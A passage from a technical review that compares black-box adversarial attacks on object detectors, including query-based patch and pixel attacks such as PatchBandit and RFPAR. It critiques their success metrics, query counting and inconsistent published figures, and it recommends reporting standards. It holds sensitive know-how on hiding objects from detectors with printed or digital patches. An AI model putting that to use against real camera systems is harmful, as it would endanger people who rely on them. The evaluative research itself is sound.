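The extra queries could be worthwhile in some cases. A single map can serve all three goals, so an attacker trying all three would spend the queries to make it only once. A label-only attacker also can't run the ordinary version of Square Attack, which needs a score to lower. Still, 2,344 queries to attack one object is a lot compared with RFPAR, which used 1,254 on average to hide 91 per cent of the objects in whole COCO scenes on YOLOv8n. RFPAR, however, sees scores and is allowed to change some pixels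 completely.

The preliminary queries would probably also be easy for a service to spot, since they include many copies of one photograph with large parts covered.

### Images with several detections

The success rates given so far for YOLOv11n all come from images with one detection, which avoids the main reason why hiding objects is hard. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also tested images with several detections and state that the results were similar. The supplementary table seems to contradict this, because the published rates are far lower:

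| Attack on YOLOv11n | One detection | Several, as published | Several, multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, remove | 27.7% | 4.4% | 22.0% |
| PRFA, remove | 17.7% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Sparse-RS, remove | 76.9% | 13.0% | 65.0% |
| Square Attack, relabel | 5.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Square Attack, add | 79.2% | 17.3% | 86.5% |

Taken at face value, the results show that Square Attack removed boxes only about a sixth as often when the image had several detections. But it also added boxes much less often, which is odd because other objects in the image shouldn't make it harder to create a false box.

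The most likely explanation is an error in the percentages. The paper reports using 200 images, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.5 per cent. Rates such as 4.4 and 17.3 per cent are impossible with 200 images, but all the rates in the table are possible with 1,000. If the team counted successes among 200 images and divided by 1,000, every rate would be five times too low and none could exceed 20 per cent, which is consistent with the table's highest rate of 17.6 per cent.

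The last column corrects for this, which brings the rates close to those for single detections, as the paper's text says. Adding a box is then slightly easier than before instead of much harder. This is an inference from the numbers, and the team's raw counts would confirm or refute it.

Removal would still be somewhat rarer in images with several detections. With 200 images, a rate of 22 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the difference for Square Attack could be due to chance. The 12-point difference for Sparse-RS is probably real.

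Even the corrected rates give little indication of how well an attack can hide every object in a scene. Navaratnarajah and colleagues leave efficiently handling several detections at once to future work, whereas Evaporate Attack's 84 per cent rate on YOLOv3 counts only cases in which every object disappeared.

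## PatchBandit: hiding the main object with one visible patch

A patch attack replaces one area of the image with a pattern and leaves the rest unchanged. PRFA may change each colour value only slightly, and RFPAR scatters its changed pixels, but a patch can look like anything within its area. The attack's visibility depends mainly on the size of that area, usually given as a share of the image. People can easily see the patch, but an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera.

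In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced patch attacks on image classifiers. They used gradients to train a patch on many photographs, at random positions, sizes and angles, so that it would also work in new scenes. When they placed the printed patch next to a banana, the classifier VGG-16 labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. They expected an object detector to report the toaster and still find the other objects.

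*DPatch* supported this with an example photograph in which Faster R-CNN still found the objects despite the toaster patch. But a 40-by-40-pixel patch trained on the detector itself, placed in the top left corner by default, cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 from 0.751 to 0.029 on PASCAL VOC 2007. A patch can therefore lower a detector's accuracy without covering an object. *DPatch* calls the attack black-box only because patches trained with one detector's gradients also worked on other detectors.

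PatchBandit, which MohajerAnsari and colleagues published in June 2026, is a score-based attack that makes a new patch for each image without using gradients.

### How PatchBandit searches

As described earlier, the attacker tracks one number, the highest score for the clean image's top class, for example "dog" at 0.90. The search starts with a small square of random colours and repeats these steps:

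1. **Choose a position.** The attack estimates how well features of a position, such as its texture and its closeness to an object, predict a fall in the score. It draws one plausible set of estimates at random and picks the position that looks best under them. This method, Thompson sampling, favours promising positions but still tries uncertain ones.
2. **Update the texture.** The attacker adjusts the patch's colours with NES, using the scores of several noisy copies. NES hardly worked in PRFA's tests, but a 40-pixel patch has only 4,800 colour values to adjust.
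3. **Enlarge the patch** if the best result has not improved for a set number of rounds.

The first step measures closeness to an object using the ground-truth boxes, which a real attacker doesn't have. A variant without these closeness features succeeded about as often as the full version, on 78.9 per cent of images for YOLOv5, 89.6 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 61.3 per cent for YOLOS. However, it needed twice as many queries on Faster R-CNN (353 against 177). An attacker could also use the boxes that the detector outputs for the clean image, as PRFA does.

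### The strict suppression test

MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack as successful only if

s₀ − s ≥ 0.25 and s ≤ 0.10,

where s₀ is the tracked score in the clean image and s is the same score with the patch. The second condition usually decides the outcome, because any score that starts at 0.35 or more and ends at 0.10 has fallen by at least 0.25. A dog whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.20 fails the test, although YOLOv8 would no longer report it at its default threshold of 0.25.

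The test is less strict if the detector returns only boxes scoring above 0.25, because a dog scoring 0.24 is then omitted, so its score counts as zero and passes the test.

If the main object is a dog, the attack has to lower the detector's score for every dog in the picture, but it can ignore people and cars. This is much easier than hiding everything in the scene. The attack succeeds if the score falls far enough, even if the detector still draws a box around the object and gives it another label. In one example, a 60-pixel patch changed the top prediction from "boat" (0.91) to "cat" (0.92). MohajerAnsari and colleagues don't separate relabelled objects from missed ones, so the share of images in which the detector missed the object could be lower than their success rates.

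### Success, queries and patch area

The table compares the full attack with a version whose patch is 160 pixels wide from the start. Despite its name, YOLOS is a transformer-based detector, not a YOLO model.

| Detector | Patch | Success | Median queries | Median patch area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | growing | 77.5% | 1,079 | 8.3% |
| YOLOv5 | fixed | 71.1% | 133 | 14.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | growing | 89.7% | 177 | 0.9% |
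| Faster R-CNN | fixed | 79.6% | 111 | 14.8% |
| YOLOS | growing | 59.1% | 290 | 8.3% |
| YOLOS | fixed | 55.4% | 35 | 14.8% |

The areas correspond to squares with sides of 120, 40 and 160 pixels on an image of 416 by 416. On YOLOv5, the fixed patch uses 88 per cent fewer queries but is nearly twice as large and succeeds slightly less often. On Faster R-CNN, it uses only 66 fewer queries and covers 16 times the area. A fixed patch with sides of 80 pixels covers 3.7 per cent of the image, but the success rate falls to 48.2 per cent on YOLOv5, 66.2 per cent on Faster R-CNN and 36.0 per cent on YOLOS.

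MohajerAnsari and colleagues multiply median queries by median area to get a single score, where lower is better. With the figures above, the growing patch scores 90 on YOLOv5 and the fixed one 20. On Faster R-CNN, the growing patch does better, with 1.6 against 16. The score stays the same if the area halves and the queries double, but few attackers would consider those two results equally good. An attacker who faces a query cap cares mostly about queries, and one who needs an inconspicuous sticker cares mostly about area.

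Letting the patch grow sooner seems a better way to save queries on YOLOv5. It cut the median number of queries from 1,079 to 529, with the same patch area and nearly the same success rate, 77.7 per cent.

### Two sets of numbers that don't fit

The paper gives two medians for YOLOv5, 49 queries and 1,079 queries, and each appears in both the text and the tables. The 49 is almost certainly the number of search rounds. If each round takes 22 queries and the clean image takes one more, 49 rounds need 49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079 queries. The same formula gives the published figures of 177 queries for 8 rounds on Faster R-CNN and 133 for 6 rounds with the fixed patch on YOLOv5.

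The figure of 290 for YOLOS doesn't fit the formula, and it appears unchanged in both of the paper's tables, one of which seems to list rounds for the other two detectors. It may therefore be a number of rounds too. If so, the attack needed about 6,400 queries on YOLOS, far more than the table above shows.

The second problem is the reported fall of 0.075 in the top class's score for Faster R-CNN. A successful attack must lower the score by at least 0.25, and 89.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. The average fall should therefore be at least 0.897 × 0.25 = 0.22, unless failed attacks raised the score, and the median fall should be at least 0.25.

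On YOLOS, the fixed 80-pixel patch has the opposite problem. The score falls by 0.974, but only 36.0 per cent of attacks succeed. A failed attack lowers the score by less than 0.90, so at this success rate the average fall over all attacks can't exceed 0.94, which is below 0.974.

The column may hold different quantities for different detectors. For Faster R-CNN, 0.075 would make sense as the score that remained after the attack, since it is below the limit of 0.10. But if the scores fell by only 0.075, most of the attacks failed the stated test and the 89.7 per cent figure is far too high.

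### Covering the object or fooling the detector

A patch can hide an object simply by covering it. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, a 120-pixel square can cover a whole dog. The fixed patch on YOLOv5 has 76,800 colour values, but the median attack took only six rounds, which is very few for learning a texture. The patch's size and position may explain much of the attack's success. MohajerAnsari and colleagues don't report testing a plain square of the same size.

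Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, use a grey square as a control. They first put the square on each person, then test the adversarial patch only on images where the detector still finds the person. Suppose the square hides the person in 20 of 100 photographs, and the patch hides the person in those 20 and 40 others. The ordinary success rate is 60 per cent, but the corrected rate is 40/80 = 50 per cent.

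Their patches, trained with gradients, still succeeded against YOLO11s on 78.3 per cent of the remaining images. The detector returned no box for a person in 72.8 per cent of the remaining images and put the box in the wrong place in another 5.5 per cent. An optimised patch can therefore do much more than cover the object, at least when the attacker can use gradients.

Covering can still cause much of the damage when the patch is large compared with the object. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put patches on the roofs of cars seen from above. A random patch lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 0.562 to 0.200 and an optimised one lowered it to 0.060, so the random patch caused 72 per cent of the fall seen with the optimised one. Woo and Lee credit the optimised pattern with most of the effect. That fits the detector's objectness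 score better, which fell by 73 per cent with the optimised patch and 29 per cent with the random one.

### One patch for many images

PatchBandit has to run a new search for every image. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, instead used about 110,000 queries to make a single patch that hides people in many photographs. Their score-based attack uses BigGAN, a network that turns 120 numbers into a picture, and searches for numbers whose picture lowers the detector's "person" scores. Searching over these numbers instead of individual pixels keeps the search small and makes the patch look more natural.

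Lapid and colleagues tested the patches on the INRIA collection of photographs of people, with each patch a quarter the size of the person's box. The table gives AP for "person" at an IoU threshold of 0.50. Random search is a simple attack on the patch's pixels that uses the same query budget.

| Detector | No patch | Random search | Patch of Invisibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
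| YOLOv5s | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Lite DETR | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The random-search patches give a rough estimate of how much AP falls just from covering part of the person. They caused 18 to 31 per cent of the fall that the BigGAN patches caused, so the pattern probably matters a great deal here.

The last column shows the best of eight settings for each detector. On Lite DETR, the eight results ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, so an attacker with enough queries for only one run could do considerably worse. The budget of 110,000 comes from testing 110 candidate patches in each of 1,000 rounds. If attackers try each candidate on several photographs, they submit more than 110,000 images.

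MohajerAnsari and colleagues state that PatchBandit needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries, but that assumes it uses 49. With 1,079 queries, the difference is about a hundredfold. Both comparisons are for a single image. After about 100 images, PatchBandit has used as many queries as the reusable patch, which needs no more for further images. Cao and colleagues, who make their driving patches with surrogate models, do not query the target at all because queries are costly and easily raise alarms.

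YOLOS and Lite DETR, both transformer-based, were the hardest detectors to attack in these two studies. This may have more to do with the attacks than with the detectors. When Liang, Luo and Yuan used gradients, their patches succeeded on 61.9 per cent of images against the transformer-based RT-DETRv2 and 65.3 per cent against YOLO26s. On driving images from Waymo, the patches succeeded much more often against RT-DETRv2 (80.4 per cent) than against YOLO26s (38.7 per cent).

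### Four photographs of a printed patch

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed one patch, made entirely on a computer, and tested it on bottles. YOLOv5 detected the bottles with scores above 0.90 when there was no patch. The paper reports four results with it:

| Bottle | Distance | Top prediction with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from the front | 40 cm | chair (0.59) |
| Original, at an angle of 10° | 50 cm | TV monitor (0.35) |
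| Second bottle | 54 cm | bottle (0.41), box in the wrong place |
| Third bottle | 54 cm | bottle (0.81), box in the wrong place |

The detector reported something in all four photographs. Both new bottles fail the strict suppression test because "bottle" still scored well above 0.10. The original bottle may pass, but only if "bottle", which wasn't the top prediction, scored 0.10 or less. At best, the patch succeeded in two of the four photographs, neither of which showed a new object. MohajerAnsari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the patch transfers across objects. It changed the detector's output on the new bottles, but it didn't suppress their detection by the standard used for the digital results.

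Four photographs are too few to estimate a success rate. Two successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 93 per cent. All four were also taken from close up, where a patch works best. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed a different printed patch and found that the detector's AP rose from 0.60 to 0.85 as the distance increased from 0 to 9 metres.

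Digital tests can be a poor guide to how well printed patches work. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, photographed a patch in a room lit by a coloured lamp, then imitated the light digitally as closely as they could. YOLOv3's mAP was 0.40 in the real photograph and 0.14 in the imitation. In very bright light the printed patch stopped working, while the digital version worked at every brightness they tried.

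The best position for a patch can differ between digital and physical tests. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips laid around a car lowered its objectness score by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a patch on its roof. With printed patches on a side street, the roof patch lowered the score more, by 66 to 80 per cent, compared with 25 to 57 per cent for the strips. The printed results come from an earlier study by Du, Chen and colleagues (2022), so differences between the patches may explain part of the reversal.

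PatchBandit's digital success rates come from tuning each patch to one image, using the detector's feedback after every change. A patch can't be adjusted this way once it is printed, and *AdvScene* (2026) points out that its effect then depends on the camera's path, the object's pose and distance, and the surroundings. To prepare for this, PatchBandit can average scores over altered copies of the image during its search. On YOLOv5, this version succeeded on 79.3 per cent of images with a median of 1,582 queries, but the success test used only the unaltered image.

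## Which of these results can be compared

PatchBandit succeeds on 77.5 per cent of images with YOLOv5, Evaporate Attack succeeds in 84 per cent of cases on YOLOv3, and RFPAR hides 91 per cent of objects from YOLOv8n. These percentages measure different things. PatchBandit succeeds when it lowers one class's score to 0.10 or below, Evaporate Attack succeeds when the detector finds no objects in the image, and RFPAR's figure is the average share of objects it hides. Nguyen and colleagues warn that attacks are hard to compare fairly from published results, because studies differ in their detectors, images, measures, goals and query limits. The table gives one main result for each attack.

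| Attack | Attacker uses | Limit on changes | Goal | Victim and images | Result | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRFA | scores | L-infinity 0.05 | no box that fits an object and has its label | YOLOv3, first 100 COCO validation images | mAP 0.45 to 0.24 | mean 2,949 |
| GARSDC | scores, two surrogates | L-infinity 0.05 | fewer correct and more false detections | YOLOX, set-up as for PRFA | mAP 0.52 to 0.23 | mean 2,691 |
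| EBAD | scores, five surrogates | not stated | suppression | ATSS, number of images not stated | mAP 0.00 | 10 |
| RFPAR | scores | about 681 pixels, changed by any amount | no object scoring above 0.5 | YOLOv8n, COCO validation images, number not stated | 91% of objects removed, mAP 0.398 to 0.111 | mean 1,254 |
| Evaporate Attack | boxes and labels | L2 | every object gone | YOLOv3 | 84% of cases | – |
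| BlackCAtt (Gaussian, ReX) | boxes and labels | L2 0.039 | one box gone | YOLOv11n, COCO images with one detection | 25.1% of images | about 2,344 |
| PatchBandit | scores | one patch, median 8.3% of the image | main class's score down by 0.25 or more, to 0.10 or less | YOLOv5 | 77.5% of images | median 1,079 |

All seven attacks query the victim and use its outputs to choose what to try next, although EBAD uses them only to adjust the weights of its surrogates. Most also concentrate on parts of the image that matter to the detector. PRFA searches inside the reported boxes, GARSDC drops patches that touch none of those boxes, BlackCAtt disturbs pixels that were enough to produce the detection, and PatchBandit favours positions near objects.

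Knowing where the objects are seems to help an attack less than one might expect. Restricting PRFA's search area lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP after the attack by only 0.02, and PatchBandit succeeded about as often without this information. RFPAR can place its pixels anywhere in the image.

### Three detectors in one "YOLO" column

Song and colleagues compare RFPAR with PRFA and GARSDC in a table with a single column for "YOLO". They conclude that RFPAR lowers mAP as much as GARSDC does, with 52.8 per cent fewer queries. But each row of that column is about a different detector:

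| Attack | Victim | mAP | Fall in mAP | Share of clean mAP lost | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRFA | YOLOv3 | 0.45 to 0.24 | 0.21 | 47% | 2,949 |
| GARSDC | YOLOX | 0.52 to 0.23 | 0.29 | 56% | 2,691 |
| RFPAR | YOLOv8n | 0.398 to 0.111 | 0.29 | 72% | 1,270 |

(RFPAR's main results give 1,254 queries for what seems to be the same experiment.)

The fifth column, which is not in the original table, divides each fall by the clean mAP, as Nguyen and colleagues do in their survey. RFPAR now ranks well ahead of GARSDC. The division corrects for different starting scores, but not for some detectors being easier to attack than others. PRFA reduced DetectoRS's mAP by 33 per cent and ATSS's by 63 per cent. That gap of 30 percentage points is larger than the 25 points between PRFA and RFPAR in the table, so the choice of detector could explain the whole ranking.

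The attackers also had different limits on changes, as the first table shows, and part of GARSDC's fall in mAP comes from false detections.

A fairer comparison is possible for two of the rows because Liang and colleagues also ran PRFA on YOLOX, where it lowered mAP from 0.52 to 0.31 with 3,220 queries. The fall is again 0.21, but here it is 40 per cent of the clean score. GARSDC's lead over PRFA on YOLOX is meaningful because the detector, the limit on changes and the query cap were the same.

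All three attacks also have results for ATSS:

| Attack on ATSS | mAP | Fall in mAP | Share of clean mAP lost | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRFA | 0.54 to 0.20 | 0.34 | 63% | 3,500 |
| GARSDC | 0.54 to 0.04 | 0.50 | 93% | 1,837 |
| RFPAR | 0.227 to 0.006 | 0.22 | 97% | 1,288 |

Of the three attacks, RFPAR causes the smallest absolute drop in ATSS's mAP but the largest percentage drop, because ATSS starts at 0.227 in RFPAR's test, less than half its starting score in the other two tests.

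### Why the same detector starts at 0.54 or 0.227

Neither score is close to the published scores for ATSS. Zhang and colleagues report 0.395 with a ResNet-50 network on COCO's validation images, and 0.436 with the larger ResNet-101 on COCO's test images.

The high score in PRFA's test probably comes mostly from the choice of images. On all 5,000 validation images, Nguyen and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.581 for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and 0.528 for YOLOv3 with DarkNet-53, apparently at an IoU threshold of 0.50. On the first 100 of those images, Liang and colleagues measured 0.72 and 0.70 at the same threshold. Those 100 images may be easier than most, and a small sample also tends to raise mAP. If no image contains a toaster, for example, the "toaster" class drops out of the average, along with any false toaster detections.

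Different weights could also contribute. Nguyen and colleagues point out that software libraries distribute different trained weights for the same detector and sometimes replace them, so the detector's name alone doesn't identify the model.

The low score in RFPAR's test is harder to explain, and it isn't limited to ATSS:

| Detector | Published mAP | Clean mAP in RFPAR's test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
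| YOLOv8n | 0.373 | 0.398 | 107% |
| DDQ DETR, four-scale, ResNet-50 | 0.513 | 0.376 | 73% |
| Deformable DETR, ResNet-50 | 0.462 | 0.339 | 73% |
| ATSS, ResNet-50 | 0.395 | 0.227 | 57% |

Song and colleagues used a pretrained four-scale DDQ DETR from the MMDetection toolbox but don't name its image network. A different network can't explain the gap. For the four-scale version, Zhang and colleagues report 0.513 or 0.520 with ResNet-50, depending on the length of training, and 0.587 with the much larger Swin-L, all at least 0.137 above 0.376.

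Image selection is also an unlikely explanation. If Song and colleagues tested every detector on the same COCO images, hard images should have lowered YOLOv8n's score too, but that score is slightly above the published value.

A better fit is the earlier suggestion that the evaluation may have dropped boxes scoring below 0.5 for every detector except YOLOv8n. If so, a detector that gives many correct boxes modest scores, as ATSS may do, would lose the most.

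Image size is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe scaling images to a short side of 800 pixels for training, and a detector trained this way may do worse on COCO photographs at their original size of about 640 by 480. Running DDQ DETR on the clean images at both sizes, with and without the 0.5 threshold, would probably show which explanation is right.

### What counts as a query

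A single PatchBandit experiment produced several query counts. Besides the two conflicting medians for YOLOv5, MohajerAnsari and colleagues report 63 "queries per success". That is the lower median, 49, divided by the success rate of 0.775, so it probably also counts search rounds rather than queries. Dividing the 1,079 actual queries by the same rate gives about 1,400 per success.

Averages that leave out failed runs can be far more misleading. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share p of images, using q queries on average when it succeeds and B when it fails. The average cost of one success is then

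q + B × (1 − p) / p.

When Square Attack tried to remove single boxes from YOLOv11n's output, it succeeded in 27.7% of runs, and the successful runs averaged 274 queries. If failed runs used 3,500 queries each, as they apparently did, the attack needed 274 + 3,500 × 0.723 / 0.277, or about 9,400, queries per success. On RT-DETR-L, it succeeded in 8.1% of runs, with an average of 368 queries in successful runs. By the same calculation, it needed about 40,000 queries per success, although the averages of 274 and 368 make the two detectors look almost equally easy to attack.

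Giving every attack the same query limit doesn't make a comparison fair either. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack 10 queries, because a defender can easily notice thousands. Under that limit, DPatch, a patch attack designed for 1,000 to 20,000 steps, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 6 per cent. The survey also counts each step of a white-box attack as a query, although such a step gives the attacker a gradient for the whole image. A curve of results after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries would be more informative than a result at any single limit.

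Query counts don't include work on surrogates. GARSDC's 2,691 queries leave out 40 gradient steps on the attacker's own detectors, and EBAD recomputes its changes on every surrogate before each query. Leaving this work out makes sense if the attacker is worried about fees or being noticed, because the victim's owner never sees it. The omission matters more if the concern is time. In the survey's tests on Faster R-CNN, EBAD with two surrogates took 32 seconds per image for 10 queries, compared with 4 seconds for the white-box attack TOG.

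BlackCAtt's preparatory queries are different, because they go to the victim, so the first table includes them in the total.

### Easy and hard images

Even if two studies count queries the same way, their averages depend on the images used. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (September 2026), Xu, Wang and Lu measured how much the difficulty of hiding a pedestrian varies from image to image. They fine-tuned YOLOv8s on two pedestrian datasets, BDD100K and EventPed, and attacked it with two white-box methods, PGD and TOG. For each image, they recorded the step at which the first person vanished, up to 500 steps.

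With PGD, some images needed one step, while the hardest typically needed more than 100. Images that were hard for PGD also tended to be hard for TOG. Of the hardest fifth for PGD, 71 per cent on BDD100K and 80 per cent on EventPed were also in the hardest fifth for TOG, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

Xu and colleagues could predict much of this before running an attack. For each person, they start with the margin

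g = log(s) − log(τ),

where s is the person's confidence score and τ is the confidence threshold. They then calculate how steeply the margin falls when the image changes in the most damaging direction (the slope b) and how that slope itself changes (the curvature κ). The estimated size of the change needed to hide the person is

2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg)),

which is simply g/b when the curvature is zero. With a threshold of 0.25, a person scoring 0.90 has a margin of 1.28 and one scoring 0.30 has a margin of 0.18. If the slopes are equal and there is no curvature, hiding the first person takes a change seven times as large.

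The rank correlation between this estimate and the number of PGD steps was 0.98 on BDD100K and 0.92 on EventPed. For TOG, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.70, respectively. The high correlation for PGD is partly expected, because PGD takes small steps along the gradient and the formula estimates the distance to the threshold in that direction. TOG has a different objective, so it is a better test of whether difficulty is a property of the image.

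Using the estimate to give hard images more PGD steps and easy images fewer saved an average of 11 steps per image on BDD100K, with the same success rate.

These results are for white-box attacks, and different images might be hard for a black-box search. The test is also lenient because an attack succeeds once the detector misses one person. Xu and colleagues therefore score each image by the person who is easiest to hide, but an attacker who wanted to hide everyone would also have to hide the hardest.

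If difficulty varies as much for black-box attacks, though, it could change the averages in the first table a lot. Suppose an attack needs 200 queries on easy images and reaches a 4,000-query cap on hard ones. Its average is 1,340 queries if 70 per cent of the images are easy and 2,480 if 40 per cent are. That difference of 1,140 queries is not far from the difference between RFPAR and GARSDC, where RFPAR used 1,421 fewer, and the two attacks may not have run on the same images.

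### Do transformer and end-to-end detectors resist better?

Several tests include both transformer-based detectors and others:

| Test | Transformer-based | Others |
|---|---|---|
| RFPAR at α = 0.05, objects removed | DDQ DETR 83%, Deformable DETR 78% | YOLOv8n 91%, ATSS 92% |
| Square Attack, single box removed | RT-DETR-L 8.1% | YOLOv11n 27.7% |
| PatchBandit, successful images | YOLOS 59.1% | YOLOv5 77.5%, Faster R-CNN 89.7% |
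| EBAD from other surrogates, mAP lost | DETR 7.9% | Faster R-CNN 10.0%, YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) 5.1% |

In the first three rows, the transformer-based detectors resist the attacks better. The RFPAR result is the weakest evidence of the three, because it depends mostly on the jump in YOLOv8n's removal rate at α = 0.05. At the four lower pixel rates, Deformable DETR's removal rate is within 0.04 of YOLOv8n's.

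RT-DETR-L has the clearest advantage. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues disturbed the important pixels inside the box once, they removed 7.8 per cent of YOLOv11n's detections but only 0.10 per cent of RT-DETR-L's. However, RT-DETR-L also gave most of its objects higher scores before the attack. By the formula that Xu and colleagues use, higher scores make objects harder to hide, whatever the detector's design.

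Results on image classifiers provide some independent evidence that transformers may be harder for searches like RFPAR to fool, at least when the search can change only a few pixels. With its usual limit of 100 cycles, RFPAR changed the label on an average of 59 per cent of images for five transformer classifiers and 91 per cent for five convolutional ones. Doubling the limit raised the transformer average to 78 per cent, but took about twice as many queries as the convolutional classifiers needed.

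They don't resist every attack, though. The gradient-based attacks described earlier did severe damage to DETR and RT-DETRv2.

These tests don't show whether an end-to-end design helps by itself, because all their end-to-end detectors are also transformers. YOLO26 would allow a cleaner test because it can run with or without NMS. Attacking both versions on the same images, with the same limit and query cap, would show how much replacement boxes matter in practice.

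Older claims about detector families have a similar problem, because which family looks stronger depends on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage detectors. Evaporate Attack's results agree, but PatchBandit succeeds more often on the two-stage Faster R-CNN than on the one-stage YOLOv5, and PRFA cuts Faster R-CNN's mAP by 59 per cent and YOLOv3's by 47 per cent.

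### What a study should report

- The exact detector version, image network and weights, with its clean mAP on the attacked images next to the published score.
- The number of images and how the researchers chose them, with results for each image so that others can test the same ones.
- The input size, and the confidence and NMS thresholds used in the attack and in the evaluation.
- The share of objects removed and the share of images with no objects left, with relabelled objects counted separately.
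- The query cap, the success rate at several query counts, and the mean and median with failed runs included.
- Preparatory queries as part of the total, and work on surrogates as a separate figure.
- The size of the changes by more than one measure, with random changes of the same size as a control.
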